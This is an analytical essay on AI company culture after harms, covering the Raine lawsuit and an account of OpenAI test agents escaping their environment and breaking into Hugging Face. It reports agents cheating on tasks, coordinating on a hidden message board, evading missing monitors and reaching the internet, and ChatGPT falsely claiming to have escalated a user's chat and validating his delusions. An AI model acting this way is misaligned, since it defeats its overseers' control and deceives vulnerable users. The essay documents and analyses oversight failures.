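OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) on the day of the filing. It repeated its sympathies and warned that its answer to the lawsuit contained "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and circumstances. It said that the family had quoted his chats selectively and that it had submitted the transcripts under seal to keep them private. In December, it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. The post never mentions the argument about misuse, so an employee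 who read it would have thought that OpenAI was only supplying context, and might then have been shocked by the news reports.

### What Altman said

Altman was more candid than his lawyers. In a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, he reasoned that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and about a tenth of the world talks to ChatGPT, so about 1,500 of those people may have been using it. He said OpenAI probably hadn't saved their lives and perhaps could have been more proactive.

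This estimate is very rough. It assumes that people who kill themselves use ChatGPT as often as everyone else, and many of those who do use it will never have mentioned suicide to it. Altman also took responsibility for less than the families allege. He regretted that ChatGPT might have failed to rescue people, while the Raines allege that it made their son's situation worse.

Later that month, on the day Adam's father testified to the Senate, Altman wrote that OpenAI would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. If a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the user's parents. If it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. This was a specific commitment that staff could hold him to.

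Altman announced in October that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues. He meant it as good news, but a plaintiff's lawyer could quote it to show that he knew there were serious issues.

### How many users are in crisis?

That month, in its post about sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the shares hadn't changed, about 1.35 million of them would be in the first group and 630,000 in the second.

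These figures don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, because any product with this many users will have many who are in crisis for other reasons. But they make it harder to call conversations like Adam's unforeseeable, as OpenAI's lawyers did about four weeks after the company published them. Publishing the figures was candid, and it showed employees clearly how much depended on their work.

In the same post, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 had behaved as intended in 91% of deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. That is a big improvement, but the updated model still fell short in nearly one in ten of them.

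Known cases of harm are far fewer than the estimated number of users in crisis. Reporters at the *New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. These are only the cases reporters could find, so the true number is probably higher.

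### Why lawyers limit what leaders say

A plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements against it at trial. California law makes an exception for expressions of sympathy to a family after an accident, but the exception doesn't cover statements of fault. A company's lawyer will therefore much prefer "our deepest sympathies" to "we should have tested longer conversations". This may be why the companies' condolences sound so alike and so rarely include the kind of admission Peter Lee made after Tay.

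Improving the product can be risky too. Courts usually don't let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of negligence, since that would discourage repairs. But California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of this rule doesn't apply to strict liability, which can make a manufacturer liable for a defective product however careful it was. The families are making strict liability claims, so OpenAI's lawyers have to consider whether a jury might hear about the parental controls.

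Focal News reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. If the courts agree, product liability law would not apply and OpenAI could avoid this problem. The families answer that OpenAI made deliberate design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that these were defects. The courts' decision will affect how much legal risk any AI company takes when it announces a fix.

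Plaintiffs have already begun to use OpenAI's candour against it. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the attorneys general cite the company's admissions about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They also cite its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. An executive who reads those complaints will probably be more cautious about the next public postmortem. Altman also has a personal reason for caution, because many of the suits name him as a defendant.

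Companies can still investigate frankly in private. If lawyers commission a review to give legal advice, what employees tell them is usually privileged, so plaintiffs can't demand to see it. Privilege covers only those conversations, however. An engineer who admits a mistake to the lawyers may still have to testify about what she knew and did.

Privilege also works against the main purpose of a postmortem. Google tells its engineers to share their reviews as widely as they can. But a company that circulates a privileged review too widely may lose the privilege, so the people training the next model may never read what went wrong with the last one. Lawyers could partly solve this by keeping the analysis of fault confidential and giving engineers a separate list of technical problems to fix.

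### Do staff write less down?

Before a trial, each side must give the other its relevant documents, a process called discovery. In the petition that San Francisco Superior Court granted, the families' lawyers predicted "terabytes" of electronic data and depositions of many OpenAI witnesses. A worried message from a tester would be some of their most valuable evidence, because it could prove that OpenAI knew about a danger before a death.

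A company mustn't destroy relevant messages once it expects a lawsuit, but employees can still raise concerns by phone instead of in writing. The best evidence of an AI company avoiding written records comes from the US government's antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. In 2024, the judge wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths" to which Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail. For years, it had set many employee chats to delete after 24 hours, and it had trained staff to be careful about what they wrote. It is unknown whether the suicide lawsuits have had a similar effect at OpenAI. That would fit with how the company retired GPT-4o, when officials reportedly discussed the model's potential for harm in meetings but left it out of the announcement.

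The lawsuits also give some employees a reason to write more. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) names "John Doe Employees 1-10" as defendants alongside Altman, using placeholders that let lawyers add people once they identify them. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* kept the ten unnamed employees. An engineer who had objected to a launch would want a dated record of her objection in case she was named, while a manager who had overruled her might prefer that there was none. Employees would probably send fewer casual messages saying that a model seems odd and more formal objections to protect themselves. This would make small failures harder to catch, because most of them begin as a vague suspicion that nobody would put in a formal memo.

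Managers can reduce the legal risk of written warnings by answering them. An unanswered message about a risk is damaging evidence against a company, but the same message may help its defence if it was followed by a test, a result and a reasoned decision. Leaders who want staff to keep writing things down could explain this to them.

### What employees have said

Little is known about how OpenAI's current staff felt about the misuse argument. Employees who discuss a lawsuit in public could create evidence for the other side, so their silence doesn't mean they agreed with the argument. The best-documented internal objections concern the GPT-4o update and came before the first suit against OpenAI.

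Some insiders' warnings have nevertheless reached the courts. The state attorneys general rely on several whistleblowers and what Bernard and Hendrix call "other internal watchdogs", who indicated that OpenAI should have known about the dangers and was releasing one model after another with too little safety testing. These are allegations in a complaint, and the people who made them may not be typical of the staff. But colleagues who had raised similar worries without effect may have learned from the suits that outsiders would listen.

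Former employees have been freer to comment. Steven Adler studied about a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, one of the seven people or families who sued in November 2025. Brooks had come to believe he'd made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Fortune (2025) also quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thought the model's tendency to agree with Brooks had made things worse. OpenAI replied that it was directing users to professional help, strengthening its safeguards and encouraging breaks during long sessions.

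Adler's most troubling finding was that when Brooks became suspicious and asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI, it assured him that it had passed the conversation on for human review. ChatGPT had no ability to do that, but Brooks thought people at OpenAI were looking into what had happened to him.

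## What did OpenAI's staff see after its agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human had told them to. After Adam Raine's death, OpenAI's lawyers could list his misuse of ChatGPT among the possible causes. No customer was involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI had to explain what its own models and staff had done.

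### From a "cyber incident" to a "warning shot"

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, one day after its investigators discovered it. Sam Altman wrote on social media that the company had had "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said it was imposing strict controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity".

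The announcement came quickly and admitted the essential fact, but parts of it read like marketing. OpenAI wrote that the attack had involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged other organisations' security teams to apply for access to its models. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* OpenAI also wrote that the primary lesson was that safety must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities, which made the failure sound like a consequence of progress rather than of the company's decisions.

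OpenAI did mention one decision, which was to leave off the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure how good the models were at hacking. That is a good reason to remove a filter that makes a model refuse to hack, but not to stop watching the model, since a monitor that only alerts people doesn't affect the measurement.

Two days after the disclosure, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dodged reporters' questions about the incident and said the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). Other executives in the industry were already demanding more detail. Brockman may have been right to wait. Boris Cherny explained Claude Code's problems before Anthropic had finished investigating them, and he gave users only one of the three causes.

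OpenAI published its full explanation five weeks later, on August 26, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. The company wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The faults it described in the models' behavior were cheating on tasks, continuing when a task seemed impossible, and taking up goals that other agents suggested. During one training run, the company had sometimes unintentionally rewarded this kind of cheating.

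OpenAI also said that it had failed to run its monitoring systems on these tests. Those systems check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for dangerous plans. OpenAI already used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents. It said that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. But it had improved those monitors during the investigation, using what it had learned about the incident, so the ones it had in July might have missed more.

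This was clearly a learning response, because OpenAI named several things it should have done differently. It also blamed no employee.

### Early signs in May and June

OpenAI admitted that in late May, one of its internal teams saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents were exchanging information. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. The failure was still small at this point.

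A second warning sign came on June 27, when a security tool raised an alarm. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the staff on call traced the activity to agents using the message board and decided the test didn't need to stop. On July 4, heavy activity by the agents caused an outage. The security team opened an incident the next day, made repairs and let the tests resume, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within a week.

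OpenAI wrote that the message board's existence was "not apparent to the leaders responsible" for handling the July 5 incident. Two sets of employees had already come across it, one of them only eight days earlier. The leaders treated the outage as a security problem and fixed what they could see, unaware that colleagues knew something that would have made it look much more serious. Microsoft had a similar problem in 2022, when complaints about Sydney on a support forum apparently didn't reach the people preparing the launch.

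OpenAI said in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report, as Sabin quotes it, OpenAI said the signals "could have triggered" one. OpenAI conceded that somebody made a mistake only in the first wording.

The staff on call in June would have a fair chance of passing the substitution test. The activity came from a test of hacking ability, where agents are supposed to try odd things, so an equally careful colleague might well have let it continue. OpenAI was reasonable not to name them. But its blog post also doesn't thank the team that noticed the problem in May. OpenAI could have credited that team in front of its colleagues, as Google did with the engineer who quickly reversed his own bad change.

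### The warnings that reached executives

In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, September 29, 2026), Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

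The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection. The employees had also complained about monitoring, which OpenAI later admitted was missing from the tests that led to the break-in.

These warnings are consistent with OpenAI's account of the signs in May. The May team had seen particular agents misbehave, but not enough people in the company heard about it. The two employees had a more general worry, which they took directly to the company's leaders and got an answer. Better rules for passing on bad news would have helped with the signs in May but not with the two employees' warnings, because someone who followed such rules perfectly could still be told that the release date came first.

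The pressure to release models can't explain the whole incident. OpenAI said that the more capable of the models involved was an internal prototype it never intended to release, and that model did most of the damage. The executives may have been thinking of other models when they mentioned the schedule. But a company that rushes to test one model will probably also rush the monitoring of another.

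The two employees also said that staff had repeatedly raised concerns over several months about how the company tested its models, and that it either ignored them or acted too slowly, according to a Chinese news site's summary of the *Times* report, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, reportedly made many of the daily decisions about security, while Altman wasn't closely involved. If so, Brockman partly ran the area he was answering reporters about in July. The August post doesn't identify who decided to run the tests without monitors.

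Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes every security report or concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, but acknowledged that it needed to improve faster. Internal channels alone are not enough, though, since the two employees had reached executives without difficulty.

Outsiders who reported security flaws had mixed experiences too. In July, researchers from the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey disparaged them in a shared Slack channel for going to such lengths to prove it. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, found that his team's report of another flaw sat untouched in the official reporting programme. When he contacted friends at the company and Stuckey directly,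 they responded promptly. Stuckey's apology and quick reply to Wardle count in his favour, but any employee in that Slack channel had first seen the head of security criticise the people who brought bad news.

### What OpenAI changed

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported at the time. In its post the following week, OpenAI said the pause covered its latest models intended for release and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. It also set new rules, including these:

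- Monitors must read the chain of thought in all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.
- Clearer instructions say when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.
- After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

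The last rule is the best of these because it makes staff justify continuing a test rather than stopping it. In June, the people on call looked for a reason to stop the test and didn't find one. Under the new rule, a junior engineer who halts an expensive run at night can point to the rule if anyone accuses her of overreacting. But it covers only the most severe alerts, and the strange behaviour the team noticed in May might not have set one off.

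In September, OpenAI disclosed that one of its newest models had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. The company looked back and found earlier cases that nobody had noticed. In November, it said that it had paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, and that such training now runs without live internet access.

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns, 凤凰网 reports. The model was finished, and OpenAI's rivals were still releasing theirs. After GPT-4o flattered users, OpenAI had promised to take testers' objections more seriously. If the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra were OpenAI's own, this was the clearest sign yet that the company had kept that promise.

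OpenAI also accepted some legal risk by being candid. Two days before the August report, Alabama's attorney general was investigating the incident, and Sabin reports that other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its documents. OpenAI published the admission about the missed signs anyway. Eight attorneys general then cited its admissions in a lawsuit in October, and California sued over the break-in in November. Employees could see that their leaders had told the truth despite the legal risk, and how quickly other people used it against the company.

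Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed incidents that summer in which their agents got out of a test. But OpenAI's models had more known cases of worrying behaviour than any other company's, including about a dozen in which they broke into or tried to break into other organisations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed OpenAI's poor security and careless training, but said the other companies weren't much better.

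### The letter on pacing

About a week after the July disclosure, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the automation of AI research. The signatories warned that AI might start to improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow that progress if necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed by July 29 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

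The letter doesn't mention Hugging Face or criticise any company, so it doesn't show what staff thought of the break-in. The signatories said they were worried about what AI might do to the pace of research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, both signed, so OpenAI researchers who added their names were agreeing with their bosses rather than defying them.

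Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some probably just wanted to avoid attention from strangers, but others may have worried about what an employer would later think of them, even though senior executives had also signed.

The letter also helps explain why executives might have told worried employees to hurry. Its signatories wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An executive who believed this could sincerely support a coordinated slowdown and still refuse to delay a test to improve monitoring. To an employee asking for the delay, that executive would seem to favour caution only when others bore the burden.

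### The three dismissals

On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

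The three told a different story on social media and in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, which they published on October 8. This is what each of them says:

| Employee | Work | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that independently examined the incident | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
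| Balesni | Research on monitoring models, and the investigation | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets, and he checked with his managers |
| Wang | Co-led work on formal arguments that a model is safe | She accessed an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported the email she opened by accident within minutes |

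In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the way the company had handled and discussed the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They argued that if conduct that was normal one month could get someone fired the next, everyone would have to guess what was allowed. They also denied leaking information for a September article about OpenAI's Astra model. They said they had heard rumours about a shared board memo, but that nobody had raised it with them.

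OpenAI rejected all this. It said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). It also gave reporters an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators and letting staff raise concerns openly (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

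The two sides disagree most sharply about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while Korbak and colleagues say nobody had run an investigation like this before and the company was developing its policies "in real time". This matters because a just culture would protect someone who made a reasonable guess where no rule existed, but not someone who knowingly ignored a clear one. Outsiders can't apply the substitution test to Korbak without knowing what he sent METR.

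Forlini reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and that it didn't connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face incident. However, the company told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. OpenAI may have good reasons to say little, such as the employees' privacy, the threat of a lawsuit or the sensitivity of the information.

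Two of the three former employees worked on the investigation, which looks suspicious but may be a coincidence. If most of OpenAI's alignment researchers helped with the investigation at some point, any three who lost their jobs would probably include two who had. People on the investigation also handled more confidential material than usual and spoke to more outsiders, so they had more chances to break a rule. The former employees have reputations to protect and have given only their own side. None of this shows whether OpenAI fired them for what they did with information or for being troublesome.

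In the letter, the three worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

### How could staff read the report and the dismissals together?

Between September 28 and October 1, OpenAI's employees learned that their company had cancelled a model over safety concerns, that its executives had earlier dismissed two colleagues' warnings, and that three people who worked on safety had lost their jobs. They could interpret these events in several ways.

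An employee who trusted the leadership might see no conflict in what OpenAI did. The company admitted its mistakes, spent a lot of money fixing them and gave up a release. It then enforced its confidentiality rules, as any company has to, especially one whose internal secrets could help an attacker. On this reading, employees may say anything they like to their managers but must be careful what they send outside the company.

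Wang drew the opposite lesson for her former colleagues. She wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". In her view, the August report was candid because METR and others were investigating at the same time, and the company punished the people who had helped outsiders see too much.

A third reading doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. An employee who doesn't know why the three lost their jobs can't tell which of her own habits put her job at risk, so she will be careful about all of them. Her risk also grows the more she cooperates with evaluators, even if nobody intended to discourage her. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the company will later object to any given document she shares with an evaluator. If she shares 5 documents, the chance of at least one objection is about 5%. If she shares 50, as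 someone helping with a big investigation might, it is about 39%.

This reading seems most likely to affect how people behave, because it would apply even if all three dismissals were justified. It also fits Schein's theory, since he would expect a dismissal to make a stronger impression on staff than a memo promising not to punish anyone for speaking. Korbak said a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Colleagues who heard about this would probably remember it longer than the rules about alerts.

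The August report still gave engineers a written rule they can cite when they want to stop a dangerous run. Staff have much less guidance on telling an evaluator about such a run, which is why Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Without discussing anyone's case, the company could give examples of what staff may share, state what needs approval and who gives it, and promise that nobody who got approval would be punished for the result.

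David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, left the company after three and a half years. In an October 3 essay in *The Atlantic*, he said that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

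Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear, which the company calls "iterative deployment" (Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026)). Kevin Scott had defended much the same approach at Microsoft after Sydney, when the worst result was an upsetting conversation. If Robinson is right, OpenAI learns mainly from failures that have already happened, so even an excellent report on the Hugging Face break-in came too late.

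## How can anyone know what staff learned?

After OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in 2026, they wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A research leader told staff that the company doesn't fire people for raising concerns. Neither statement is good evidence of what the remaining employees believed, because the three no longer worked there and the research leader was trying to reassure staff.

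If staff learned something from a leader's reaction, then employees believe it, many of them share the belief, fewer held it before, and the reaction caused the change. Most kinds of staff evidence support only one or two of these claims.

### Leaked memos and chat messages

A leaked memo is the best evidence of what leaders told staff, because it preserves their exact words, but it doesn't establish what its readers or even its author believed. In his "code red" memo, Sam Altman told employees to make better use of user signals, but we can't tell from it whether anyone who read it thought of the testers he had overruled in April. Leaked memos also tend to be embarrassing, since few people would risk their jobs to leak a routine one. Executives know that memos leak and may write them partly for reporters.

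Chat messages are better evidence of belief because employees write them to each other at the time. The Slack messages about Grok's praise of Hitler are the best example from these episodes. Chat messages still leave out everyone who was too frightened to write or didn't care, and people adjust what they write to what colleagues will accept.

A leak can also give a little evidence about how safe staff feel raising concerns with their managers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a 2025 leak about xAI asking more than 200 employees to film their faces to help train Grok. The anonymous insiders worried about what xAI might do with the recordings. Employees who expected a fair hearing from a manager would have had less reason to go to a reporter.

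### Interviews, resignations and open letters

Interviews can uncover things nobody wrote down, such as why a tester kept quiet in a launch meeting. Reporters can also check an account against documents, as the *New York Times* did with the two employees who had warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring. But the people who agree to talk are rarely typical. Suppose 400 of a company's 4,000 employees think it is unsafe to speak up. If 10% of them would talk to a reporter, but only 0.5% of the other 3,600 would, the reporter will interview 40 people who think it is unsafe and 18 who don't. About 69% of the people interviewed will hold that view, compared with 10% of all staff.

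Employees naturally try internal channels first, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. If so, outsiders will hear mostly from people those channels failed, and very rarely from an engineer whose manager listened and fixed the problem.

A resignation statement can show what one person concluded, often in detail. Its author is usually named and so could lose their reputation by exaggerating. However, people who leave may be unhappier than those who stay, or may just be rich enough to leave. They may also hold back criticism to be polite. The xAI cofounders who left in February 2026 thanked Elon Musk warmly, as people often do when they might need a former boss's goodwill.

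More than 1,200 people signed the July 2026 open letter on pacing AI research, far more than any reporter interviewed. But a signature shows only that someone was willing to support the text, and organisers who want many signatures have a reason to keep it mild. Readers also can't tell employees who disagreed from those who agreed but were afraid to sign.

### Court records and anonymous posts

Lawsuits can produce documents that nobody chose to leak, and witnesses testify under oath, so court records are excellent evidence of who warned whom and when. They are less useful for learning what the rest of the staff thought, because lawyers look for whatever helps their client. A complaint is also only one side's account, and a settlement may end the case before anyone testifies.

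Even a legal judgment may not settle what colleagues learned. The Future of Life Institute's index describes a senior Google sales employee in Britain who told an employment tribunal that the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager's misconduct. Google denied it, and the judge dismissed all three of her claims. A colleague who followed the case might conclude that Google had treated her fairly, or that reporting misconduct leads to losing your job and spending two years in litigation.

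Employee review sites such as Glassdoor and anonymous forums such as Blind let people comment without waiting for a journalist or lawyer to find them. Very pleased and very annoyed employees have the most reason to post, and an overall rating mixes the quality of management with pay and working hours. Readers often can't tell whether the writer works at the company. For example, nobody has verified who wrote the anonymous post about Llama 4's training. A sudden run of similar posts after an incident is a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence on its own.

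### Why some people say nothing

Many of the people who could correct a one-sided picture have signed agreements that discourage them from speaking. Confidentiality clauses cover what employees learn at work. Non-disparagement clauses forbid them from criticizing the company, often even after they leave, and equity clawbacks let the company take back shares they have already earned. The Future of Life Institute says public disputes over OpenAI's non-disparagement and clawback clauses led up to the June 2024 "Right-to-Warn" movement, which called for stronger whistleblower rights.

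Even a small risk of losing shares can keep someone quiet. If a former engineer owns $3 million in shares and thinks there is a 2% chance that giving an interview would cost her all of them, the expected cost is $60,000. She gains nothing from the interview except perhaps a clear conscience. The people with the most to lose often joined early and stayed a long time, and they tend to know the most.

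Companies now place different limits on what current and former staff can say. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public statements but don't restrict internal reports or reports to regulators. It said it uses non-disparagement clauses only when both sides agree not to criticise each other. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. Meta has enforced one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

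A lack of leaks is therefore hard to interpret. The index treats it as a possible sign that a company deals with problems internally. Yet the index also found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, three companies whose whistleblowing policies scored close to zero. Their staff may be content or afraid to speak, or reporters may have no contacts among them.

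### What whistleblowing policies can show

A whistleblowing policy is a written promise about how a company will treat people who report wrongdoing. The Future of Life Institute used public documents and companies' own survey answers to assess nine companies' policies on 29 criteria, and gave each a score out of 10. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. The other five scored 1.0 or less.

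All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work, such as by tracking how long investigations take, how often people suffer retaliation and whether those who report are satisfied. The institute also gave a zero when it had no information, so some companies may collect these figures privately. The scores measure what companies promise rather than what staff believe about those promises. The index calls Meta's policy reasonable in quality but says the company undermines it by suppressing dissent.

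The details can still explain why staff might be afraid to talk to outsiders. OpenAI scored zero for protecting employees who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, whereas Anthropic and Google scored 10. OpenAI told the institute that it fully protects disclosures outside the company, but that its policy specifically covers agencies that enforce laws. METR, the nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face break-in, isn't such an agency. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, months before OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who says the company's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR. An employee who read the policy closely after his dismissal would have found little to reassure her about talking to an evaluator.

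### Staff surveys

Of these sources, only a survey routinely reaches people who would never contact a reporter. It can also show how common a belief is and, if repeated, whether the belief has changed. The Future of Life Institute's standard for good practice includes at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". The institute's notes on the nine companies' reporting cultures cite no survey results.

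Surveys are likely to make a company look better than it is. Employees who doubt that their answers are anonymous may give safe ones, and the most worried may not reply. Suppose 600 of 1,000 employees respond and 75% of them agree with the statement, which meets the standard. If only half of the other 400 would have agreed, the true figure is 65%, which is below the standard.

Staff surveys can also leave out contractors, including the annotators who are often the first to see a model's worst answers. A company that can choose whether to publish its survey results will be more willing to do so when they are good.

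### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, outsiders began to work inside two of these companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving METR staff access much like an employee's. Six of them received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

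Someone who spends months in an office can notice things a survey would miss, such as who goes quiet when an executive joins a meeting. But METR's published work at Anthropic has been about other matters. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's roughly fifteen staff interviews between August and October, for a study of how much AI was speeding up research. Even if METR had asked about speaking up, fifteen interviews couldn't have ruled out a serious problem. If 18% of employees were afraid to raise concerns, a random group of fifteen would include none of them about one time in 20.

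Redactions also limit what outsiders can learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. It would have less reason to redact staff's answers about fear, because they wouldn't help a rival train a model, although quotations could identify the speakers.

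It's unclear whether METR's remit at Anthropic includes culture. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that embedded evaluators should check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, and should report incidents (quoted in Gyges (2026), *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He didn't mention culture there, but checking commitments is a way to measure follow-through, and it's hard to investigate an incident properly without learning how people reacted to it. Gyges doubts that METR is independent enough for the job, because METR itself says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Those ties could help METR gather evidence from employees, since an engineer may tell a friend what she wouldn't tell an auditor, but they could also mean that METR hears mostly from employees who are friends with its staff.

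OpenAI's programme is narrower. On November 16, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), all four assignments concern models and the systems for testing and monitoring them, not culture. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert people's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of alignment tests and says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Altman had promised employee-level access, but AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it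 won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a good argument for looking at culture too. It points out that the danger a model poses often comes as much from the company's working practices and safeguards as from the model. One of its examples is how the company responds to concerning behaviour.

Even with a wider remit, Apollo might not be able to publish what employees told it. Its agreement, quoted by Mowshowitz, bars it from publishing information based on discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule reasonably guards against an evaluator repeating an engineer's mistaken remark about a training run, but it works badly for beliefs, since the main way to confirm that employees are afraid is to ask other employees. If ten engineers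 told Apollo that they had stopped reporting problems, OpenAI could decline to attest to it. Apollo could then disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, which would at least make readers suspicious.

Findings that can't be published could still go to people with power over the chief executive. For example, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. What employees say about speaking up could be shared the same way.

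### Testing the claim that speaking up is unsafe

A good way to judge evidence for the claim that "staff learned that speaking up is unsafe" is to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. At a company with thousands of employees, a reporter can almost always find someone who says people are afraid. Suppose the chance of such a quotation is 95% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false. Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance before seeing the quotation should then raise that to only about 54%. If a big drop in a well-run survey has a 50% chance of appearing when the claim is true and a 5% chance when it is false, seeing that drop should instead raise the probability from 50% to about 91%.

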